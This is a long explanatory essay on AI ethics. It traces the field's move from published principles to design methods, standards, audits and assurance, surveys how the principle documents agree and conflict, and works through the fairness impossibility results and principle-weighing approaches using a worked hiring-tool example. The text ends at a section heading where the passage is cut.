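# From principles to assurance: how AI ethics changed its methods, and why its principles contradicted one another

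## The three phases of AI ethics and the terms used to describe them

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies how artificial intelligence affects people and societies, and how those who build and use it should behave. *A high-level overview of AI ethics* (Kazim and Koshiyama, 2021) describes it as a young field that grew out of worry about AI's impact, and as part of a wider ethics of digital technology. Some of the worry came from public failures. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had shown bias against women, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay spread racist and sexist messages on Twitter. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the cases that made companies fear for their money and reputations.

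Companies, governments and professional bodies have published lists of AI ethics principles, given developers instructions for building systems responsibly, written standards and commissioned audits. Writers on the field often arrange these efforts in a sequence. The one examined here comes from Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama, researchers at University College London who also work at Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services.

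At the start of the 2020s, Kazim and Koshiyama described three broad phases of AI ethics in *The Interrelation Between Data and AI Ethics*, a paper mainly about how assessments of AI should relate to data protection. In their account, the field began with sets of principles. Next came an "ethical-by-design" approach, in which engineers treated ethics as a problem to solve while building a system. In the third phase, which they called current, the task was to standardise the discipline and make it operational. They used "assurance" as a broad term for this work, covering both certification and audit, and named another paper, *AI Assurance Processes*, after it. They described the phases in a few sentences, without giving dates or claiming that one phase ended when the next began.

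Their 2021 paper, *A High-Level Overview of AI Ethics*, aims instead to introduce basic concepts and sketch the field's approaches and themes. Holistic AI's *AI Ethics 101*, a short introduction that refers readers to a full-length paper, also divides the field in three, but by kind of approach: principles, processes, and an "ethical consciousness" that covers codes of conduct and company culture. Ethics by design falls under processes, legal standards fall under principles, and assurance has no heading of its own. Only the division in the paper on data protection is a history, so merging the two would be a mistake.

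### The sequence in dates

Ayling and Chapman (2022), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, date the phase of principles to 2016–2019. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought more than 100 researchers and other thinkers to Asilomar in California, where they drew up 23 principles for AI research. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued its AI Principles, and an expert group set up by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. *AI through the looking glass* cites an inventory of over 160 sets of guidelines, most of them from after 2018.

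Design guidance had begun to appear by the end of that period. *Artificial Intelligent Ethics in the Digital Era* (2020) proposed an "ethical by design" method modelled on privacy by design, an older approach in which engineers protect personal data from the start of a project. The European Commission's *Ethics by Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, guidance for its 2021–2027 research programme, went further by listing concrete tasks that teams could fit into their existing development methods.

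Most of the landmarks in standardisation and audit came later. *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (Barrance, Kazim and colleagues, 2022) records three. The engineering body IEEE issued IEEE 7000-2021, a standard on handling ethical concerns during system design. In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government unit, published a roadmap for an AI assurance industry. New York City passed a law requiring annual bias audits of AI hiring tools, due to take effect in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations should manage their AI, was still awaiting approval in July 2023, according to *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), published by the CDEI under its later name, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. By 2025 the British Standards Institution was certifying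 organisations against the standard, according to *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), the accountancy body ICAEW's report from a conference it held.

### One claim about fairness in six forms

The terms in this history are easy to confuse, partly because they can all apply to the same claim. Suppose a company builds a tool that reads job applications and recommends people for interview. A hundred people apply from group A and a hundred from group B, and the tool recommends 50 from group A and 30 from group B. The claim is that the tool treats applicants fairly.

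| Term | Meaning | The claim about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general statement of what AI developers or users ought to respect, with no test of whether they have | "Hiring tools should treat applicants fairly." |
| Design process | A way of building a system that assigns ethical tasks to each stage | "Before training begins, the data lead checks whether past hiring records would make the tool treat applicants unfairly, and records the answer." |
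| Standard | An agreed document of requirements or guidance, issued by a recognised body, that people can check a product, process or organisation against | "A tool treats applicants fairly only if the lower group's recommendation rate is at least 80% of the higher group's." |
| Audit | A structured examination against stated criteria, ending in a finding | "The rates are 50% and 30%. The lower is 60% of the higher, so the tool does not treat applicants fairly under the standard." |
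| Assurance | Giving other people justified confidence in a claim, by means of evidence and usually an independent check | "Employers have good grounds to believe that the repaired tool treats applicants fairly, given these test results and this outside review of them." |
| Certification | A formal statement by an outside body that something meets a standard | "We certify that the repaired tool meets the standard's requirement for treating applicants fairly." |

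The largest step is from design process to standard. Nobody could show that the hiring tool breaks the principle without first settling what "fairly" means, whereas the tool either passes or fails the 80% rule. But somebody had to choose both the 80% figure and the comparison of recommendation rates, because neither follows from the principle.

A standard need not contain any such figure. ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, covers how an organisation runs its policies and controls for AI but does not specify how any product must perform. At the ICAEW conference, Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution distinguished testing products from certifying organisations. A company could therefore hold a certificate for its AI management while its hiring tool still recommended 50 and 30. McGarr also described accreditation, in which another body checks that the testers and certifiers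 do their work properly.

"Assurance" is the least settled of the six words, so the phase named after it has unclear boundaries. For Koshiyama and colleagues it means declaring that a system conforms to predetermined standards, practices or regulations, which is close to certification. The UK government's roadmap uses it more loosely, to mean building confidence in something by evaluating and communicating reliable evidence about it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes assurance, which looks ahead, aims at improvement and may be voluntary, from audits, which have connotations of looking back, punishing and checking compliance. The same paper acknowledges that earlier work had used "auditing" for much the same activity. In a guide to assurance tools, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) held that the open-ended assessment of risks does not strictly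 require independence. In 2025 Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told the accountants that the term had no fixed definition.

### Other histories of the same years

In 2020, Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described three waves of AI ethics. Her account starts much like Kazim and Koshiyama's, with high-level principles and technical fixes for problems such as algorithmic bias, but her third wave is one of advocacy and legal action. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) quotes her as saying that this wave seeks "practical mechanisms for rectifying power imbalances". In the case of the hiring tool, an auditor compares 30 with 50 and reports a failed criterion, while someone in Kind's third wave might ask why applicants had no say in whether the employer used the tool.

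In 2019, Jessica Morley and colleagues made a simpler, two-step division, arguing that the debate had focused on the "what" of ethical AI and given too little attention to the "how". They collected 106 methods and tools, matched them to five principles and to stages of development from business planning to monitoring, and found most of them very hard to use. Their division does not specify whether the "how" is a design method, a standard or an audit, and later writers have placed the move from "what" to "how" in different phases. Ayling and Chapman place it in the current phase, alongside impact assessment, auditing and standards, and after a phase of ethical-by-design work. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, place it in a second moment that is already over. The boundaries between phases therefore depend a good deal on who draws them.

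For Hladikova and colleagues, the third moment consists of contextual tools, which use the language of a particular industry and require no deep background in philosophy. They do not define any of their three moments by assurance. They built an open-source tool of this kind, with a part for autonomous driving, and in January 2024 sent a survey to 40 companies in that industry, receiving nine responses. The participants found the tool relatable but often commented that its language was still high-level, the same fault that Hladikova and colleagues find in the earlier moments. Nine responses are too few to establish that a new period has begun. *Ethics as attention to context* had also already called for closer attention to context as a complement to principles.

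These histories agree about the first stage but differ about the last. Kazim and Koshiyama, whose history ends with assurance, were working on audits, and Hladikova and colleagues, whose history ends with contextual tools, were presenting one. The last stage of such a history therefore seems best read as partly a proposal.

Burr and Leslie object to dividing AI ethics into successive phases. They suspect that Kind's waves reflect Twitter trends and conference culture more than the longer development of applied ethics. They trace that development through bioethics and human rights to the twentieth-century atrocities that gave rise to both. They also deny that legal action and campaigns for justice abandoned principles, because a demand for justice draws its legitimacy from values such as dignity and fairness. They prefer to speak of "interlocking dimensions" of one long effort, and their objection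 applies equally to an account that ends in audits.

### Whether the phases replaced one another

If each phase ends when the next begins, the three-phase account implies a sequence that can be checked against dates. It implies that standards work started after the principles were finished, that organisations lost interest in writing principles after about 2019, and that they lose interest in design guidance once assurance begins.

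The three phases overlapped. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI since 2017, the year of the Asilomar principles. Proposals for auditing algorithms had been published by 2020, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) mentions four audit and assurance pilots that a University College London team had carried out by April 2021. New design guidance continued to appear, such as the AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), which offered a step-by-step process for every stage of a system's life. In May 2026 The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, returned to principles it had first published in 2018, and its *Ethical by Design* (2026) describes their core as unchanged.

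The clearest counterexample is the Health CARE-AI framework, a set of ten principles for health education, research and care from July 2026. Sonnenberg, Wiljer and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care*, developed it by the Delphi method, in which participants rate draft statements over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views in between. In all, 303 people took part at some stage, 75 of them completed the final round, and all ten principles passed the 70% threshold for inclusion. Sonnenberg and colleagues undertook the work because they judged that existing documents, including the OECD's, established values but gave clinicians and teachers little direction for routine work. According to the three-phase account, that complaint should have moved the field on from principles, but the group responded to it by writing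 more principles, along with an implementation guide and a toolkit.

The methods are also older than the order of the phases suggests. Ayling and Chapman trace impact assessment to the 1960s and to American environmental law, decades before anyone wrote principles for AI. *This is Just a Prototype* traces ethics in software design back more than 30 years. Between 2017 and 2023, people in AI were largely adopting methods that other fields already had.

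The supposed phases coexist within single organisations. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* describes how the drug company AstraZeneca broke its ethics principles into more concrete statements, wrote a playbook for developers, set up a board to review high-risk uses, and then underwent an audit. *Ethics as a service* (2021) proposed a similar combination of a code of principles, a process for applying it during design, and regular audits of the whole company's behaviour.

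A weaker reading of "phase" is still possible. The word may only describe what people in the field thought was missing at a given time: agreed values around 2018, methods for developers around 2020, and later a way for outsiders to check the results. The dates fit this reading fairly well, though Kazim and Koshiyama support it with their own sense of the debate and do not count how much work of each kind appeared each year. Their third phase was also partly a forecast. They wrote about standards that people were proposing and formulating, and in July 2023 the British unit still found many AI standards unfinished.

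The phases accumulated, and the later work depends on the earlier. Auditors need criteria, which standards can supply, and the people who write standards use principles to decide what to measure. A techUK (2024) account of British guidance describes standards and assurance as putting regulatory principles into practice, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, lists norms and standards as the source of the criteria for assurance. Kazim and Koshiyama also treat standards as translations of values. A defect in the principles therefore remains when attention moves to audits. If two principles conflict, whoever writes the standard has to deal with the conflict or pass it on to the auditor.

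## Agreement, conflict and contradiction among AI ethics principles

Standards writers and auditors inherit fewer conflicts when the published principles fit together well. Four surveys have compared these principles, and all found a large overlap in vocabulary, though they selected documents and grouped their contents differently.

### How far the documents agree

A scoping review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Jobin and her colleagues sorted the contents into eleven principles and counted the documents that mentioned each. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and only these five appeared in more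 than half. Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) analysed just six documents, among them the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and the tenets of the Partnership on AI. Each had to be less than three years old, concern AI's effect on society as a whole, and come from a reputable organisation of at least national scope with many kinds of members. Floridi and Cowls fitted most of the documents' 47 principles under the four commonly used in bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which means both that people should be able to understand how a system works and that somebody should answer for the way it works.

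In 2020, Fjeld and colleagues found eight common themes in a sample of 36 documents. According to the summary in *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97%, transparency in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and human control of technology in 69%.

Corrêa and colleagues then assembled the largest of the four samples, 200 documents from 37 countries, by combining two public collections, removing duplicates and searching the web for more. Team members each read a share of the documents and recorded the principles and the words used to define them, and one person then reviewed the whole set. They sorted the principles into 17 groups. The most common were much the same as in the earlier surveys, plus a group for reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which 78% of the documents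 mentioned. Governments most often asked for transparency (89.5% of their documents), companies for reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups for fairness (88.2%).

These counts depend on how broadly each survey defines its categories. Jobin and colleagues put equality, diversity, accessibility, redress and access to AI's benefits under justice and fairness, so a document could count toward the total of 68 by mentioning any one of them. They counted privacy separately, while Floridi and Cowls put it under non-maleficence. Privacy's share is 56% in one survey and 97% in another, a difference that must come from the choice of documents, the coding or both. Papers also disagree about whether the European Commission's guidelines include fairness. *All that glitters is not gold* (Rees and Müller, 2022) compares four sets of principles and marks fairness as absent from the guidelines, while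 *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists it as one of their four principles.

The samples are also geographically lopsided. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues gathered, 58 came from the United States and 63 from Western Europe, but only seven from Latin America and one from Africa. The team could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, and acknowledged that this might have excluded relevant views. So the surveys give good evidence that organisations in rich countries, mostly between 2017 and 2019, chose similar headings, but much less reason to think that they meant similar things by them.

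### One word, several meanings

Transparency was the most common principle in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, but the documents that recommended disclosure differed on what to disclose. Some recommended that developers publish source code, and others that they publish a system's limitations, the evidence for using it, the money invested in it or simply the fact that AI was in use. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tended to propose audits, whereas most proposals for technical solutions came from the private sector.

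Corrêa and colleagues compared some of the definitions. The research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, asked developers to explain decisions "when appropriate" and to give users enough information about a system's purpose, function, limits and effects. The accountancy firm PwC wanted people to be able to examine the models, explore the training data and see the reasoning behind each decision. The company with the hiring tool could meet Tencent's definition by giving applicants a clear page of information, but it would also have to let people examine the model and its data to meet PwC's.

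Definitions of fairness vary even more. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, linked fairness to AI that provides socio-economic opportunities for all. New Zealand's AI Forum defined it as AI systems that "do not unjustly harm". A hiring tool that wrongs nobody but creates no opportunities for people who rarely get interviews meets the New Zealand definition but not the Internet Society's.

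Some of these differences come from loose wording, and a glossary would resolve them. "Transparency", for example, may refer to an organisation or to an algorithm, and a company can be open about both. A glossary would not resolve other differences. Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", an established philosophical term for ideas whose interpretation depends on a person's wider political and moral beliefs. One person may think fairness means equal treatment today, while another thinks it means making up for past exclusion. Even if they understood each other, each would reject the other's definition, but both could still sign the same declaration.

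### Five faults that "contradictory" may name

A critic who calls AI ethics principles contradictory might have any of five complaints in mind:

- Strict contradiction: nobody can follow both principles in any case to which they apply.
- Conflict: people can follow both principles in some cases but not in others.
- Ambiguity: one word stands for several different demands.
- No rule of priority: the documents do not settle which principle should give way when two conflict.
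- No common foundation: the principles rest on different views of what matters morally, or of whose interests count.

Strict contradiction is the most serious of these and the hardest to find. The best candidate is a disagreement over accountability that Jobin and colleagues report. One view is that people should hold an AI system accountable much as they would a human, and the other is that only humans should ever be ultimately responsible. If the hiring tool wrongly rejects someone, it bears some of the responsibility under the first view and can bear none under the second. The same clash would arise in every case of harm, which makes the contradiction strict. By contrast, a company can satisfy both "respect privacy" and "be fair" by running a fair tool on data that people have freely given it. The contradiction over accountability lies between documents by different issuers, so a company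 can avoid it by adopting only one of them. It becomes a practical problem mainly for someone trying to merge the lists.

Conflict is much more common. The House of Lords committee on AI held that nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". According to the Asilomar principles, "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Floridi and Cowls cite both as statements of the principle of autonomy, and a developer can easily follow both when building a navigation app or a spam filter. They conflict when a government chooses to delegate the decision to fire a weapon, because respecting that choice would break the committee's rule.

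Jobin and colleagues point to a similar clash between avoiding harm at all costs and balancing risks against benefits. The two conflict only when a system harms someone. For example, the makers of an imperfect hiring tool can foresee that it will turn away some suitable people. A ban on all foreseeable harm would rule out the tool, but a comparison of risks and benefits might favour it if human recruiters turned away more of them.

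Privacy and the prevention of bias are harder to reconcile. The Montreal Declaration called for AI development to "seek to eliminate all types of discrimination". Several of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed called for developers not to collect data without informed consent. To find out whether the hiring tool discriminates, the company has to know which group each applicant belongs to, for example by ethnicity, religion or disability. Many applicants would rather keep this information from an employer. If they all volunteer it, the company can respect their privacy and check for bias. If a large share decline, it has to choose between an incomplete check and some way of finding out without asking.

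Corrêa and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they tried to count how many men and women had written the 200 documents. The writers had not stated their gender, so the team used software that guesses it from first names and likely nationality. They acknowledged that such software is prone to gender bias and cannot identify people who are neither male nor female. An employer that guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names would face similar errors, and would also create sensitive records about people who had chosen not to supply that information.

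Jobin and colleagues describe a broader version of the conflict. People who want to "unbias" AI ask for ever larger and more diverse datasets, while people who defend privacy want individuals to have more control over their data. The conflict is real, but collecting less data, limiting who can see it and adding statistical noise to published results all reduce it. The surveyed documents recommend such measures for protecting privacy.

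Ambiguous wording can make compatible principles seem to conflict, so reviewers should check for it before counting a conflict. Some guidelines tell developers to build public trust in AI, and one warns against excessive trust. These agree if "trust" means confidence that matches how reliable a system is. Ambiguity can also hide a conflict. For example, the Internet Society and New Zealand's AI Forum would disagree if they had to approve the same hiring tool.

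Lists of AI ethics principles seldom include a rule for which principle takes priority. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Rees and Müller recall, do have such a rule. A robot must obey human orders unless they would lead it to injure a human being, and must protect itself only where this is compatible with the laws above. Among AI ethics principles, Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them, and Mittelstadt notes that there is no universally accepted hierarchy. Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that the European Commission's expert group recognised in its own guidelines that tensions may arise between the principles, with no fixed solution. One example is the tension between preventing harm, such as terrorism, and respecting human autonomy.

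The charge that the principles have no common foundation is harder to test, because most of the documents do not spell out the theory behind them, though their wording sometimes reveals it. The Montreal Declaration says AI should promote "the well-being of all sentient creatures", while the IEEE's principle is to "prioritize human well-being". Floridi and Cowls classify both as beneficence. But the two documents would support different conclusions about an AI system for poultry farms that lowered the price of food and made the birds' lives worse, because they disagree about whose well-being counts and how much. Defining "well-being" more carefully would not resolve that disagreement.

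Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022) argue in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* that the documents come mostly from the Global North and carry values that other societies may not share, so the apparent consensus may reflect one prevailing culture. The geography of the surveys supports the claim about where the documents come from, but it does not show how deep the differences in values go, since a sample with one African document provides little evidence of what African writers would reject. Floridi and Cowls also concede that their six documents came from western liberal democracies or from initiatives with a global scope, and that their framework would benefit from a wider range of views.

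### Two measures of fairness that cannot both hold

The conflicts so far set one principle against another. Fairness can also conflict with itself, and here mathematicians have shown exactly when.

In a larger round of recruitment, the hiring tool from the earlier example assesses 1,000 applicants from each group. Of these, 500 in group A and 200 in group B are suitable for the job. The tool recommends 500 people from A, of whom 400 are suitable, and 200 from B, of whom 160 are suitable.

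| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Suitable but not recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and not recommended | 400 | 760 |

Of the people the tool recommends, 80% are suitable in both groups (400 of 500 in A and 160 of 200 in B), so an employer can rely on its recommendations equally for each group. It also misses 20% of the suitable people in each group (100 of 500 in A and 40 of 200 in B). But it recommends 20% of the unsuitable applicants in A (100 of 500) and only 5% of those in B (40 of 800), so an unsuitable applicant from A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from B. The tool would also fail the 80% rule, because it recommends 50% of all applicants in A and only 20% in B.

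A programmer cannot remove the gap between 20% and 5% without changing at least one of the other figures. To see why, let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who are suitable. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool does not recommend, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it does.

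Suppose a group has *N* applicants. It then has *p* × *N* suitable ones, and the tool recommends *p* × *N* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every suitable person recommended there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones: at a PPV of 80% this is 0.2/0.8, or one for every four. Multiplying gives the number of unsuitable people recommended:

*p* × *N* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The group has (1 − *p*) × *N* unsuitable applicants in all. Dividing by this number gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

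FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A, *p* is 0.5, so the first term is 1, and FPR = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, *p* is 0.2, so the first term is 0.25, and FPR = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The last two terms are the same in both groups, so the whole difference in FPR comes from the base rates.

The company can equalise the false positive rates only by making something else unequal. It could recommend 160 unsuitable people from group B instead of 40, which would raise B's rate to 20%, but then only half of those recommended from B would be suitable. It could recommend 125 people from group A, 100 of them suitable, which would lower A's rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the tool would then miss 400 of the 500 suitable people in A. Or it could improve its predictions for A until it recommended 400 suitable people and only 25 unsuitable ones. Both error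 rates would then match across the groups, but 94% of those recommended from A would be suitable, compared with 80% from B.

Chouldechova (2017) published this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. She showed that if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The one useful exception is when a tool recommends only suitable people, because the PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

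Chouldechova's study grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. She found that Northpointe's claim held, at least approximately, for the cut-offs that mattered. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, some imbalance in the tool's error rates was then unavoidable. ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about their figures but disagreed about which measure a fair tool should satisfy.

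In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for tools that give each person a score instead of a yes or no. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool can predict perfectly. Calibration within groups requires that 70% of the people in either group who score 0.7 be suitable, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires suitable people to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same of unsuitable people.

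The hiring example shows why. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal its base rate, which is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. The two balance conditions require the average score of suitable people, *y*, and the average score of unsuitable people, *x*, each to be the same in both groups. In group A half the applicants are suitable, so 0.5*y* + 0.5*x* = 0.5, which gives *x* = 1 − *y*. In group B a fifth are suitable, so 0.2*y* + 0.8*x* = 0.2, which gives 4*x* = 1 − *y*. Both equations can be true only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Every suitable person must then score 1 and every unsuitable person 0, which is perfect prediction.

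Kleinberg and his co-authors assumed a tool that is given facts about each applicant but not the applicant's group, and that estimates exactly how likely people with those facts are to be suitable. Their theorem also applies to real tools, whose estimates are less exact, and to scores that human recruiters assign. Settling for rough equality helps little, because the three conditions can all come close to holding only when base rates are close or prediction is nearly perfect. How much inequality remains depends on the numbers. If 480 of the applicants in group B were suitable, a tool with the same PPV and false negative rate as before would have a false positive rate of 18.5% in B and 20% in A, a difference few people would complain about.

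Equal predictive value and equal error rates conflict, but they do not strictly contradict each other, because both can be achieved in some cases. The conflict comes from the ambiguity of "fairness", which covers both measures, and it is unusually hard to resolve. Better engineering can reduce it by making fewer errors, but no design will satisfy both measures outside those exceptional cases. Fairness is also, as Chouldechova remarks, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The mathematics relies on someone having correctly judged who is suitable. If managers underrated people from group B for years, the figure of 200 may itself be a product of discrimination, and equal error rates measured against it would be weak evidence of fairness.

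### Specification and weighing

Moral philosophers have long worked with principles that conflict, and many do not consider this a defect. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross argued that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repaying kindness and not harming others, which he called *prima facie* duties. Each one always counts in favour of an act, but it settles what a person ought to do only if no weightier duty opposes it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to help the victims of an accident, but should make it up to the friend afterwards because the promise still counted for something.

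On this view, a conflict between two principles in a particular case does not show that either is false. Ross also denied that the duties have a fixed order of importance. A serious promise may outweigh a small kindness, but a great need may outweigh a small promise. His reasoning counts against ranking AI principles the way Asimov ranked his laws. If privacy always outranked fairness, the company could not ask applicants even one mildly personal question to uncover severe discrimination, while the opposite ranking would let it investigate their families to improve its statistics slightly.

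Ross left the weighing to judgement about each case, and two sensible people may judge differently. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress offered more structure in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Floridi and Cowls borrowed four principles from it. As Mittelstadt explains, those principles must be specified and balanced in each context. Specification narrows a principle until it gives direction in a certain kind of case. For example, "respect autonomy" might become "obtain informed consent before surgery, except in an emergency when the patient cannot respond and delay would be dangerous". Balancing deals with the conflicts that remain. In later editions, Beauchamp and Childress say that whoever overrides a principle must have good reasons, a realistic prospect of achieving the aim and no morally better alternative, and must infringe the principle as little as possible.

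Specification greatly reduces the conflict between privacy and the prevention of bias. The company could adopt this rule: "Applicants may state their group or decline to. We use the answers only to test the tool for bias, keep them apart from the applications, and delete them after the test." Applicants keep control over what they reveal, and the company gets some of the data it needs. The company still lacks data on applicants who decline, and the conditions on balancing help it decide whether to infer that data. Guessing ethnicity from names would probably not meet those conditions if a voluntary survey of past applicants could show well enough whether the tool is biased.

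It helps less with the two measures of fairness, because they conflict mathematically. The company cannot follow a rule that "recommendations are equally reliable for both groups and errors are equally common in both", so it has to choose between the measures, and moral reasons can guide the choice. When a court uses a risk score to set bail, a false positive may deprive an innocent person of their liberty, so a gap in false positive rates is serious. In the hiring example, a false positive gets an unsuitable person an interview. The worst error for applicants is a false negative, which turns away someone who could do the job, and the tool makes that error equally often in both groups. A company could reasonably accept the gap between 20% and 5% in hiring but consider a similar gap intolerable in a courtroom. Chouldechova makes a related distinction between tools whose high-risk label brings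 a penalty and those whose label brings extra support.

This reply has limits. Some moral norms may share no common measure, and Mittelstadt expects AI developers to face true dilemmas that principles of this kind cannot resolve. Some rights may also be unsuitable for weighing at all. The European guidelines treat certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and exempt from balancing. Developers must then work out whether a given case involves dignity, a word that, according to Jobin and colleagues, the guidelines they reviewed do not define. People can also use weighing to justify what they already wanted to do, unless someone has to give reasons that others can challenge.

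Even so, the reply answers much of the charge. Conflict is normal among principles worth having, and a list that never produced any would probably require very little. If Ross is right, the lack of a fixed ranking is not a fault either. The reply does not resolve strict contradictions, which are rare, because no amount of weighing makes it possible to both hold a machine responsible and deny that it can be responsible. Ambiguity in a broad principle is harmless as long as someone later makes the principle specific.

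The lack of a common foundation matters less than it seems, because people can reach the same principles from different moral theories. Beauchamp leaned towards utilitarianism, which judges acts or rules by their consequences, and Childress towards an ethics of duty, yet they wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* together. But people who share principles may still weigh them differently. Two people who disagree about whether birds matter morally will not agree on the poultry system however carefully they deliberate, so the lack of a common foundation is still a problem on some questions.

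The most widespread remaining fault is a version of the missing rule of priority. Most of the documents had neither a procedure for specifying and weighing their principles nor a person or body with the standing to use one. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear how anyone should resolve conflicts or who should oversee the ethics of AI. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues read, 96% laid down norms and only 2% offered practical tools for carrying them out.

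Mittelstadt doubts that AI development has institutions like those that turn principles into specific rules in medicine. He also argues that agreement on a principle does not justify the rules people derive from it, so each step of specification needs its own justification. If the documents provide none, developers decide as they see fit. For example, two companies could endorse the same principles and buy the same hiring tool. One could adjust it to make its recommendations equally reliable across groups, while the other could equalise its false positive rates across groups. Both could truthfully report that they had acted on the principle of fairness.

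## Why the principles came out inconsistent

Doctors also work with broad principles that can conflict. According to Mittelstadt, medicine copes better because it has four things that AI development lacks.

### Four differences from medicine

Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors owe patients a fiduciary duty (a duty to put another's interests ahead of one's own). The company that develops a hiring tool sells it to employers, and its managers owe their fiduciary duties to shareholders, so the applicant is nobody's client. Mittelstadt argues that ethical decisions then become a contest between interests instead of a joint effort. He grants that hospitals have to stay solvent and that private firms develop many therapies, but says strict regulation protects patients from these commercial pressures.

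Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, covered professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. Respect for patients' own choices came later. Scandals forced some of the changes. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about a 1974 law on research and then the Belmont Report on research ethics. AI developers come from many disciplines, have had no comparable reckoning, and may never learn whom their systems have harmed.

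The third difference is that medicine has proven methods for putting principles into practice. Doctors seldom cite the four principles of bioethics when treating patients, because ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents have already turned them into more specific guidance. Methods for bringing values into software design existed, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

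Finally, doctors face legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor may have to pay damages or may lose their licence. Most software engineers need no licence, so they can go on working even if a professional body expels them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. A code has an effect only when an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it.

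If Mittelstadt is right, we would expect developers in different sectors to derive conflicting requirements from the same principles, and the conflicts to last. The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores fits this prediction, because no professional body could decide which measure of fairness a court's tool had to satisfy.

Medicine has had similar problems despite its professional tradition and common aim. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study belonged to an old profession with a code of ethics and a licensing system, yet the study lasted 40 years, until a newspaper report exposed it in 1972. This suggests that outside accountability matters more than professional tradition. *Ethics as attention to context* reports that critics of bioethics found its four principles too abstract and too inattentive to particular cases, which is the same complaint people now make about AI ethics. A common aim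 also does not prevent conflict, since a doctor devoted to two patients must still choose between them when only one intensive care bed is left.

The most serious objection is that the four differences explain only what happened after the principles were published. The lack of licences and ethics committees helps to explain why conflicts between principles went unresolved, but not how the conflicts got into the documents.

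### Authors with different aims

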